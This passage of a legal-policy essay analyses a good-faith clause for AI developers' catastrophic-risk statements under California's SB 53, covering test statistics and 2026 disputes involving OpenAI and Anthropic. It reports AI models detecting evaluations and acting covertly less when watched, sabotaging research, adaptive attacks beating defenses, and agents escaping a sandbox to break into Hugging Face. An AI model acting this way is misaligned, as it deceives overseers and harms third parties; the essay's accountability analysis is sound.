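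*The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 federal appeals court decision, is the classic answer to the defense that a company followed common industry practice. Two tugboats were towing barges of coal up the Atlantic coast when a storm sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their crews missed weather reports that led other tugs to take shelter. The owners pointed out that hardly any tug company supplied radios, but Judge Learned Hand held them responsible. He accepted that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new equipment and that courts have the final word on what care requires.

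The case concerned how to run a tugboat, but its principle also applies to how a developer describes its model's safety. Hand stressed that a suitable radio was inexpensive and reasonably reliable. Some precautions in AI testing are similar. With little effort, a developer can publish the number of trials next to a result, or search its test records for signs that the model had detected that it was being tested. A court could find it unreasonable to make a confident safety claim without taking these steps, even if no developer took them. Hand's reasoning gives much less support for requiring a new, unproven test that would take a year.

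Outside review is stronger evidence of reasonableness, but only for the subjects the reviewer examined. In *BarChris*, the directors could rely on the 1960 figures that the company's auditors had checked, even though some were wrong. But the S.D.N.Y. judge did not excuse a director who mistakenly thought the auditors had checked every number in the registration statement. A developer whose outside laboratory tested only for cyberattacks cannot use the laboratory's approval to support a claim about biological weapons. The approval is also stronger evidence if the laboratory tested the final model rather than an earlier version, and if it had months rather than days to do so.

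Approval from an industry body deserves less weight. The FTC says that a favorable finding by a self-regulation group does not automatically protect an advertiser, and a state court could treat approval from a developer-funded trade association the same way. Independent reviewers of AI are still scarce. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, concludes that California will have to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

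The developer's own framework is probably the best place for a court to start. The company chose its thresholds and tests before it knew how a particular model would perform, so it can hardly call them unfair. If the framework requires the company to treat a model as dangerous until tests show otherwise, and the tests were inconclusive, it would be unreasonable to announce that the model is below the threshold. But following the framework does not by itself make a company's statements about risk reasonable. If a company promised a single written quiz as its test for biological risk, running the quiz would keep that promise but would not make it reasonable to say "our model poses no biological risk."

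### How reliable risk assessments are

Recent research gives a court good reason both to allow for wide disagreement about risk and to distrust confident claims. The numbers below are for models that developers have since replaced, but the problems with the methods remain.

One problem is that models can recognize tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell safety tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from 61 datasets. Given one test and one example of real use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the human comparison group reached 92 percent.

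A model's ability to recognize tests matters if it changes what the model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from its user. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained model mentioned more often in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. When the researchers edited that reasoning, covert actions became rarer if the model thought it was in a test and more common if it did not. Some of the improvement may therefore exist only in tests. The experiment supports the statement "We observed covert actions in 0.4 percent of our tests," but not the broader claim that "the model almost never acts covertly."

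A careful assessor may decide that its tests support no conclusion. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 says that the evaluation company Apollo Research tested an early version of the model. The model's outputs so often included remarks about being tested that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further work, and Apollo gave no formal assessment.

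People who know a model well can also disagree about it. For the same system card, Anthropic asked 16 of its staff how much the model raised their productivity, which bears on how far AI could speed up AI research. Their estimates ranged from 30 percent to 700 percent. This was a small survey of opinions, and respondents may have understood the question differently. Still, publishing the median of 100 percent without the range would give readers a false sense of precision. Separate organizations can disagree too, as METR and Anthropic did in 2026 over an early warning threshold.

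Even a large experiment can leave it unclear whether AI helps novices with laboratory work related to making a virus. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to do such work with or without AI models. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and a later analysis of the pooled results estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made novices less successful, to 2.62.

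From these results, a careful developer could reasonably write either that the models gave little practical help or that they probably gave some. It would not be reasonable to write that "a controlled trial proved that AI does not help novices", because the data are compatible with a more than twofold increase.

Forecasts of risk are even less reliable. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The median expert did not expect AI to reach that level before 2030, but testing indicated that a model had already done so by April 2025.

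These findings also change what developers can reasonably say. In 2023 a company might have taken a clean test result at face value without being careless. By December 2026 any frontier developer should know that models can detect when they are being tested, so a careful one would check whether its model did so and report it if it affects the result.

### What 300 clean trials support

A simple calculation can show how much a test result establishes. Suppose a developer tries to get past its own safeguard, which is supposed to refuse requests for help with biological weapons, and all 300 attempts fail.

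If the safeguard's true failure rate is *p*, and each attempt is independent of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance is 5 percent. For 300 attempts, solving (1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05 gives a bound of about 0.01, or 1 percent. A shortcut known as the rule of three estimates this bound by dividing 3 by the number of clean trials.

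The developer wants to announce that the safeguard fails less than once in 10,000 attempts. By the same formula, it would need 29,956 clean trials. If one of those trials failed, it would need about 47,000 in total. With only 300 trials, the developer can hardly distinguish a very good safeguard from a mediocre one. A safeguard that fails once in 10,000 attempts would pass all 300 about 97 percent of the time, and one that fails once in 1,000 would pass them all about 74 percent of the time.

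| Wording | Do 300 clean trials support it? |
|---|---|
| "The safeguard blocked all 300 attempts in our test." | Yes, as a report of what happened |
| "For attempts like those we tested, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 percent." | Yes, if the trials were independent |
| "The safeguard fails less than once in 10,000 attempts." | No, unless the developer has other strong evidence |
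| "Nobody can get past the safeguard." | No, and no number of trials could support it |

The developer may well have other evidence, such as a second filter that checks every answer, or an earlier version of the same safeguard that passed 50,000 trials. It could then reasonably estimate a failure rate below 1 percent, provided it explained that the estimate did not come from the 300 trials alone.

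A low failure rate can also mislead readers who don't know how many attempts to expect. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts against a safeguard that fails 1 percent of the time has about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. The chance is about 1 percent if the safeguard fails once in 10,000 attempts.

The calculation depends on assumptions that real tests often violate. If the developer wrote 30 different requests and reworded each one ten times, the 300 attempts are not independent, because a safeguard that blocks one version of a request will probably block the others. In the worst case, the test is equivalent to only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound rises to about 10 percent. If the model detects that it is being tested, its 300 refusals may also be a poor guide to how it behaves outside tests.

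Adaptive attackers break the assumptions most severely, because they base each attempt on earlier refusals instead of picking requests at random from the developer's list. Once an attacker finds a method that works, she can reuse it or publish it, and the failure rate for everyone who copies her could jump from almost zero to almost 100 percent. Testing a fixed list of requests can't put a limit on that rate, no matter how many trials pass without a failure.

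*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defenses against attacks on language models. The original evaluations of most of these defenses reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defense, they succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. A developer that tested a safeguard only against a fixed list of attacks can reasonably report the result, but it should not present that result as a measure of how the safeguard would hold up against a determined person. It would have a better basis for a broader claim if it hired skilled attackers, gave them time to adapt, and reported whether they succeeded and how long they took.

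### Whether uncertainty can excuse a claim to certainty

Uncertainty widens the range of estimates that a careful developer could publish, but it does not make claims of certainty more reasonable. If the evidence is consistent with a yearly risk anywhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, a developer could defend a best estimate of 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 20,000. The same evidence makes "there is no risk" harder to defend, because the width of the range is a reason for doubt. An estimate of 1 in 10 million also needs support, and the fact that nobody can disprove it is not enough.

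*Wielgos* complicates this view. Commonwealth Edison published a single figure for the cost of its reactors, with no range and only what Easterbrook called "boilerplate" cautions, and the court protected it. But Easterbrook relied on everyone understanding that such a figure is "almost certainly wrong". Readers took $3.34 billion as an estimate even though it looked exact. Few members of the public would read "our model cannot help make a biological weapon" as an estimate. A bare number could therefore be reasonable in a technical appendix but not in a television interview.

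It can be reasonable to state a claim with certainty. For example, a developer can say without qualification that a model "cannot browse the internet" if it runs on a machine with no network connection, because the claim depends on the machine and not on how the model behaves. If an employee has secretly connected the machine to a network, the statement is false but probably excusable, since the company had a sound reason for its confidence. A developer may define a term such as "ruled out" to mean only that the model passed a listed set of tests. If it wants to rely on that meaning, it should give the definition next to the claim.

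Companies may respond by hedging everything, but a blanket warning doesn't automatically make a statement reasonable. If a developer wrote "we cannot rule out catastrophic risk" about every model it released, readers would learn nothing about which models are dangerous. And if its tests showed that a model had helped 40 of 50 novices complete a dangerous procedure, "we cannot rule out some assistance" would badly understate what it knew. The developer would have to report the result, because a careful developer with that evidence would no longer be uncertain about whether the model helps.

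## Three disputes over what OpenAI and Anthropic said or published

Three disputes from 2026, two concerning OpenAI and one concerning Anthropic, show how the good-faith clause might apply to real statements. Only California's law covers them, because the RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027. No court has decided any of them, so any view of how the clause applies is legal argument based on the public record.

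### GPT-5.3-Codex and its misalignment safeguards

OpenAI published the system card for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The model was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Within days the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' safety promises, accused OpenAI of breaking the new law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The group argued that a High rating required safeguards against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release.

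OpenAI had anticipated the complaint in a note near the end of the system card. It wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and "could give the impression" that any internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity required these safeguards. The company said it had meant to require them only when this cybersecurity ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI did not think the model had such autonomy.

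Critics rejected this reading. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an essay that presents the Midas Project's findings, reports that the AI commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

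#### The alleged breach

The main charge is that OpenAI failed to follow its own framework, and the good-faith clause cannot excuse that. OpenAI did not publish its Frontier Governance Framework until May, so in February the Preparedness Framework was the obvious candidate for the document SB 53 required. If the Preparedness Framework required the safeguards, OpenAI's honest belief that it didn't would be no defense.

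A court could still use what OpenAI meant when it wrote the framework to help interpret an unclear sentence, but should give that intent little weight. SB 53 requires publication so that outsiders can hold a developer to its commitments, and outsiders can only go by the published words. In contract cases, courts often read ambiguous wording against the side that wrote it. OpenAI could reply that a framework is not a contract and that courts hesitate to penalize anyone for breaking an unclear rule, but that reply is weaker because OpenAI wrote the rule itself.

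OpenAI also could not easily treat its note as an amendment, because a developer that changes its framework must publish the changed version and a justification. In the note, OpenAI promised clearer wording in "future versions".

If the critics' reading is right, the system card makes the breach hard to deny. OpenAI disclosed there that it monitored its employees' use of the model for signs of misalignment only after the fact, and conceded that such monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on the risks of internal use. A Safeguards Report is the internal document in which OpenAI shows that its protections are sufficient.

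Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy, and it acknowledged that it had no robust test for this. It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a public benchmark. The other evidence in the system card points both ways:

- The model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage cyberattacks, run by the security firm Irregular.
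- On OpenAI's own simulated networks, it solved 12 of 15 scenarios, while its predecessor had solved eight. OpenAI wrote that its behavior there suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
- Testers at the U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it still producing new results after tens of hours of work.
- Apollo Research found that it was better at sabotaging AI research than earlier models. Apollo thought this might weaken safety arguments that depend on a model's inability to cause harm, although the tasks were short.

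None of this proves that the model had long-range autonomy, since "improved" does not mean "sufficient". But OpenAI handled two similar uncertainties differently. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, whereas on autonomy it relied on a lack of evidence. OpenAI may have been entitled to do this if the framework left the decision to its judgment, but a court would still want to know why it took the cautious approach only on cybersecurity.

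#### The statements about compliance

The clause could matter for what OpenAI said about the release. Three statements are candidates for a charge under the statement ban.

The first is in the system card's introduction, which describes the High rating as "activating the associated safeguards". A reader who knew the framework might have assumed these included the misalignment safeguards. The later note corrects that impression, and a court following *Omnicare* would read the two passages together. The Attorney General could fairly criticize the layout because the note is on page 29, as Gallagher points out, but the note is plain enough that the card as a whole is probably not misleading on this point.

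In the second statement, an OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities based on proxy evaluations". This is hard to attack because the spokesperson gave the basis for the claim, and that basis is plainly weak. The statement would be misleading if OpenAI had unpublished results suggesting otherwise.

The third is the spokesperson's remark that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". If a court held that OpenAI had broken its framework, that confidence would have been mistaken. Under *Omnicare*, a sincere but mistaken opinion is not false, so OpenAI might not need the clause. OpenAI would need the clause if California's courts took a stricter view of opinions, or if it had left out something important, such as advice from its own lawyers that the safeguards were mandatory.

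Good faith would then depend on when OpenAI adopted its reading. An email written while the company was drafting the framework, explaining that the safeguards applied only to autonomous models, would be strong evidence of good faith. A message from January asking how to launch without the required safeguards would be very damaging. The words "recently realized" help a little, because OpenAI disclosed the problem before anyone accused it, but they also show that it knew about the competing reading when it said it was confident.

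OpenAI's best argument that its statement was reasonable is that it had already published the wording problem, its own interpretation and the limits of its tests, so readers could judge the claim of compliance for themselves. A more careful spokesperson would have said that the company believed its interpretation was correct. If internal records support OpenAI's account, the clause would probably protect the statement, but the benefit would be small because OpenAI could still owe up to $1 million for the breach.

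The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment in large-scale internal use. That month OpenAI had disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a contained test environment and reached the internet. The incident does not make a statement from February unreasonable, but a company that repeated the statement in August would have to take it into account.

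### The Astra releases and the missing risk tiers

OpenAI's second dispute is about what it did not publish. On 14 September, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, in a new analysis, had accused OpenAI of at least three violations that year. The analysis covered the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September.

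By then OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework, which states that it "is our Frontier AI Framework" for the purposes of SB 53. It covers four categories of danger (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and sets out three risk tiers for each except harmful manipulation. According to the Midas Project, none of the three system cards assigned a tier in any category or included an assessment of loss of control.

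OpenAI replied that it was confident in its compliance and that it shared its findings through its system cards and safety frameworks. It called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and said the newer document explained how its practices matched specific legal requirements. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

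#### What the framework promised

The framework's wording is less strict than the accusation implies. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that it reviews the tiers when deciding whether to accept a remaining risk. Neither sentence clearly commits OpenAI to publishing a tier for every model. It also described its tiers for loss of control as "exploratory", except for risks from AI self-improvement.

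Other sentences are firmer. OpenAI states that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from three of the categories, including loss of control. It says it documents the results in a report, which it identifies as SB 53's transparency report, and that "we also publish details of these assessments" in system cards or elsewhere at launch. A reader of these sentences would expect at least a short account of loss of control when a new model came out, whether or not the account mentioned a tier.

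The four categories differ in importance under SB 53. Harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, is not on the law's list of catastrophic risks, so a missing assessment of it is a weak basis for a case in California. OpenAI included it in a document that also serves as a summary for the European Union's code of practice. A missing assessment of loss of control is a much stronger basis, because the framework's definition nearly matches the statute's wording on models that evade control or do things that would be crimes if a person did them.

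For cyberattacks, OpenAI could argue that it published the substance under another name. Its announcement said Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That closely matches the framework's description of Tier 3, so a reader could infer the missing tier. A court that accepted substantial compliance might treat the missing label as a technicality. OpenAI has no equally close substitute for loss of control. The Preparedness Framework covers AI self-improvement, which the newer document treats as one source of loss of control. But testing whether a model can do AI research does not show whether it can evade monitoring.

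#### Whether the clause applies to a missing document

The clause exempts "a statement", so it would not excuse OpenAI for failing to publish something it had to publish, even if the company honestly believed the Preparedness Framework results were enough. The right charge depends on why the assessment is missing, which outsiders can't tell.

| Possible explanation | Likely penalty ground | Role of the clause |
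|---|---|---|
| OpenAI did not assess loss of control | Failure to comply with its framework | None |
| OpenAI assessed it but did not publish the results | A transparency report that does not comply with the law, and probably failure to comply with its framework | None |
| OpenAI published the substance under other headings | Perhaps none | None needed |
| OpenAI wrongly told readers that it had published the results | Forbidden statement, in addition to any breach above | It may excuse the statement |

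In the second row, producing a complete report from its files would not help OpenAI, because SB 53 requires publication. The redaction rules also do not let a developer omit a whole subject without mentioning it.

The Attorney General might argue that the gap amounts to a false statement, but that would be difficult. Under the reasoning in *Macquarie*, leaving loss of control out of a system card is usually a pure omission. It would be a half-truth only if the card claimed to summarize all the catastrophic risks OpenAI had assessed. The Attorney General could also challenge the framework, where OpenAI wrote in May that "we also publish" details of its assessments. If OpenAI intended to do so in May, later failures would not make that statement dishonest. But after three releases without the promised details, the sentence would describe OpenAI's practice poorly, and repeating it in a new version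 of the framework would be hard to defend as reasonable.

A prosecutor has little reason to take this route, because a charge over the missing assessment requires no proof that anyone was misled and gives OpenAI no chance to use the clause. The statement ban would be useful mainly if OpenAI's general assurances were false. Its September claim that it was confident in its compliance raises the same questions as its February claim, but a court would have less basis for finding the September claim reasonable. In February OpenAI had published the ambiguity it was relying on, whereas in September, judging by the replies that Forlini quoted, it did not explain why the tiers were missing. OpenAI might have given a fuller explanation elsewhere.

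Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini that companies may choose their rules but must then follow them. If a court counted each release as one violation, OpenAI's maximum penalty on a single ground would be $3 million.

### Anthropic's estimate of research acceleration

The third dispute is over whether one sentence Anthropic published understated what the company knew. It differs from the other two because nobody has accused Anthropic of skipping a safeguard or withholding a required document.

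Anthropic released its latest risk report on 14 August 2026. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had raised its broad estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" and saw signs that its models' ability to do AI research was accelerating. The risk report also covered an unreleased model, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) described as more capable than Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

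Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy had set an early warning threshold at the point where AI progress was twice as fast as before AI began speeding it up. In the public report, the company said it was below that threshold ("but not yet by a factor of 2") and was less confident in this assessment than before.

METR, which had access to the less certain private version, published its criticism on 5 November. Brinsa reports that METR calculated from the private report's figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

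#### Anthropic's reply

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, responded on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster.

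METR's findings support his point about uncertainty. In its companion assessment, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain. Most of METR's team thought that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa notes that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team. On the benchmark index METR used, the factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on assumptions about task difficulty.

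METR's October estimate does not show that the August sentence was false. It covers a later period, compares that period with years in which AI was already helping researchers, and includes acceleration from causes other than AI. METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. News coverage tended to omit these qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), for example, summarized the finding as development "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". METR's review of the August report is more relevant. It considered the models that existed on 15 July and found it plausible, but not certain, that they had crossed the threshold.

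#### Whether research acceleration is a catastrophic risk

Before considering the clause, a court would have to decide whether the statement ban covers the sentence. Faster AI research does not by itself meet the statutory definition of catastrophic risk, because finishing a year's research in six months is not one of the kinds of incident it lists.

The Attorney General's best argument is that the ban also covers statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic published the sentence in a section called "Risks from automated R&D", as part of an argument about whether catastrophic risk was low. In it, Anthropic said it hadn't reached an early warning threshold, which is a tool for managing that risk. On this view, the ban covers the sentence even though the acceleration is not itself a catastrophic risk.

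Anthropic could reply that this reading makes the ban too broad, because almost anything about a company's research speed, including how many engineers it hires, could affect its safety planning. That objection works for a remark about hiring but not for a number the company itself chose as a warning level, so the Attorney General's reading is probably better for this sentence. It would be weaker if an Anthropic executive had only told a reporter that AI was making programmers more productive.

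Statements about the framework are a less promising route. Anthropic's legal document under SB 53 is its Frontier Compliance Framework, but the threshold is in its voluntary policy. A claim about the threshold therefore concerns compliance with the legal framework only if that framework adopts the same threshold or refers to the policy for it. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the policy, with risk tiers but no binding mitigations.

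The answer might differ for OpenAI, because its Frontier Governance Framework lists self-improvement as a possible source of loss of control. A misleading statement by OpenAI about a similar threshold could therefore concern both catastrophic risk and its legal framework. Two companies could face different charges for publishing the same sentence about research speed because they organized their documents differently.

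#### How the clause would apply

If the ban covers the sentence, the clause could decide the case, because the Attorney General would have no other violation to charge. The private report is the most important evidence on both parts of the test.

The text mostly helps Anthropic on good faith. People whose best estimate was just below two could honestly write "not yet by a factor of 2". But the text also shows that they had considered the opposite possibility and left it out of the public sentence. Removing it to protect confidential data would be consistent with good faith. If someone removed it because crossing the threshold would be embarrassing, Anthropic would have trouble showing that it meant to give an accurate overall impression.

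In May, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of Anthropic's February risk report, and wrote that it expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with the updated review. A company that gives an outside critic its private analysis and expects publication makes its mistakes easier to catch. That suggests honesty in general, though it can't prove what anyone believed about a particular sentence in August.

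Reasonableness is harder for Anthropic to show. An indicator of 1.97 is only 1.5 percent below the threshold of two, and nobody can measure research acceleration that precisely. A careful developer could say that its best estimate was slightly below two, but "not yet" suggests that Anthropic could tell whether it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic softened this by publicly admitting reduced confidence, but it didn't tell readers that it thought it plausible that it had already crossed the threshold.

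Anthropic could still argue that the difference was immaterial, since METR agreed overall that the risk was low. A critic could respond that Anthropic made the number more important by telling the public to treat a factor of two as a warning.

The Attorney General would have a difficult case on this evidence. Coverage and materiality are both open to dispute, and the private report supports Anthropic's sincerity. But if the state established both coverage and materiality, the clause might not protect Anthropic, because the sentence was more definite than the company's own analysis.

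Anthropic changed its position in an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, stating that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Because the threshold applies to expected as well as observed acceleration, the filing does not show that the August sentence was wrong about the models of that time. Anthropic's internal forecasts from that summer could show what it already expected in August.

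## Whether the clause protects a company sued under other laws

The good-faith clause probably does not protect a company sued under a different law, and several older laws on misleading business statements apply even to honest speakers. In November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, used one of them to sue OpenAI over its assurances about safety.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

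Bonta filed *People v. OpenAI* in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The case concerns a July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a testing environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. The state alleges that about 700 agents carried out roughly 17,600 hostile actions in two and a half days, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

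California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* identifies two main assurances by OpenAI as misleading. The company had said that it robustly monitored its models and that it tested them in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) strong enough to contain them. Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escaped agents for weeks before the attack, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. He also says OpenAI has since admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

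Attorneys general from other states had raised the same point in August. In a joint letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), they wrote that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its "secure and isolated" environment really was secure and isolated.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for recognizing when agents act against its instructions or goals.

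The caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public bodies sue to end a public nuisance. Bonta wants an injunction, an order to give up profits, abatement of the alleged nuisance, and civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation.

SB 53 does not appear in the caption or the complaint's introduction, and Headwaters Wire's account of the suit lists no SB 53 claim or penalty. The state could still cite SB 53 in its unfair competition claim, because the Unfair Competition Law allows a plaintiff to base a claim on violations of other statutes.

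The state alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for. Under SB 53, OpenAI could argue that breaching that framework did not violate the compliance duty, because by July it had named a newer document, the Frontier Governance Framework, as its framework for the law. That argument is of little use against an unfair competition claim, because a company that publicly promises monitoring and does not provide it may have misled its customers, whatever the document's legal status.

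The nuisance claim is mainly about what OpenAI did, so the good-faith clause, which covers only statements, could not excuse it.

The same is true of an earlier suit over the attack. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes a complaint by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology under California's computer crime law, which forbids "knowingly" accessing a computer system without permission. The group also cites a new Civil Code section that bars a developer from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". What OpenAI knew will matter in that case, and Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that the group accuses it of knowing that hundreds of agents were out of control. But the honesty of OpenAI's public statements would not settle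 the case, because the dispute is about knowing access to computers.

### What each law requires the company to have known

Suppose a developer's product page tells business customers, "We test unreleased models only on machines with no internet access," but a contractor's mistake has left one machine connected for three weeks. The company checks its machines every month, and everyone who approved the page believed it. Suppose also that the false statement is material and concerns how the company manages catastrophic risk. SB 53's good-faith clause would probably excuse it.

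#### California's Unfair Competition Law

The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. In an ordinary fraud case, the plaintiff has to prove that the defendant meant to deceive. But in *Committee on Children's Television v. General Foods* (1983), the Supreme Court of California held that a plaintiff suing under the Unfair Competition Law need only show that members of the public are likely to be deceived. The developer could therefore be liable for its product page even though it was honest and careful. Its honesty would still help when the court sets a penalty, because the court must consider whether the misconduct was willful.

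A claim that a practice is "unlawful" is different because the plaintiff has to show that the company broke some other law. If that law is SB 53's ban on false statements, the company can rely fully on the good-faith clause. A statement that the clause exempts does not violate the ban, so the plaintiff cannot use the ban to show that the statement was unlawful.

Borrowing the ban through the Unfair Competition Law would matter most for smaller developers, since SB 53's own penalties do not apply to them. The Attorney General could seek an injunction against a startup and up to $2,500 per violation. Some local prosecutors can also bring such cases, whereas only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's penalty. The startup could respond that lawmakers deliberately left companies of its size out of the penalty section. That argument is fair for SB 53's own penalty but weaker against a separate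 statute that applies to businesses of every size.

Private plaintiffs can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, but they cannot collect civil penalties and must have lost money or property. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organization can meet the loss requirement by diverting staff time to respond to the practice it challenges. That ruling may help four nonprofits that sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November.

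Their complaint, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026), opens with the companies' own warnings. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, putting the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. The nonprofits say the companies are right about the danger but have no realistic plan to prevent it. The good-faith clause doesn't affect that argument, because the nonprofits treat the warnings as true.

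#### California's False Advertising Law

The False Advertising Law, section 17500 of the Business and Professions Code, is closer to the good-faith clause. It covers untrue or misleading statements made to sell goods or services, but only if the speaker knew they were untrue or misleading, or should have known by using reasonable care. The developer with the misconfigured machine would have a good defense, since monthly checks are some evidence of reasonable care.

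Under the good-faith clause, the company probably has to prove that it was honest and reasonable, while under section 17500 the state must prove carelessness or knowledge. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the company could lose under SB 53 and win under the False Advertising Law.

That advantage is limited, because a prosecutor can usually add an Unfair Competition Law claim over the same advertisement. That law bans misleading advertising whether or not the advertiser should have known it was misleading.

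#### New York's consumer and business fraud laws

Section 349 of New York's General Business Law forbids deceptive business practices. In *Oswego Laborers' Local 214 Pension Fund v. Marine Midland Bank* (1995), New York's highest court asked whether a practice was likely to mislead "a reasonable consumer acting reasonably under the circumstances". Unlike the good-faith clause, this test applies the reasonableness standard to the consumer. The plaintiff need not prove that the company intended to deceive. Private plaintiffs must also show that the conduct was aimed at consumers, which would be easier for a page selling a chatbot than for a technical appendix.

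Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law lets the Attorney General sue over repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business. Its definition of fraud includes any deception or misrepresentation, and courts generally do not require proof of intent. A single misleading statement can be enough if it affected more than one person. The Attorney General could also treat a violation of the RAISE Act as the "illegal" act. The good-faith clause would then apply, as it does to a borrowed violation in California.

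A company can win without a good-faith defense. In 2018 New York's Attorney General sued ExxonMobil under section 63(12) and the Martin Act, the state's securities fraud law. The state argued that the company had used lower carbon costs in its planning than it told investors. At the end of the trial, the state dropped the fraud claims that required intent. It lost the rest in December 2019 because the judge found no misstatement that would have misled a reasonable investor. An AI developer could likewise argue that a statement was true, immaterial or an honest opinion.

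The table applies each law to the product page.

| Law | Does the state need to show fault? | Likely result for the honest, careful developer |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 or RAISE Act statement ban | No, but the good-faith clause may exempt the statement | Excused |
| Unfair Competition Law, fraudulent practice | No | Liable if the public was likely to be deceived |
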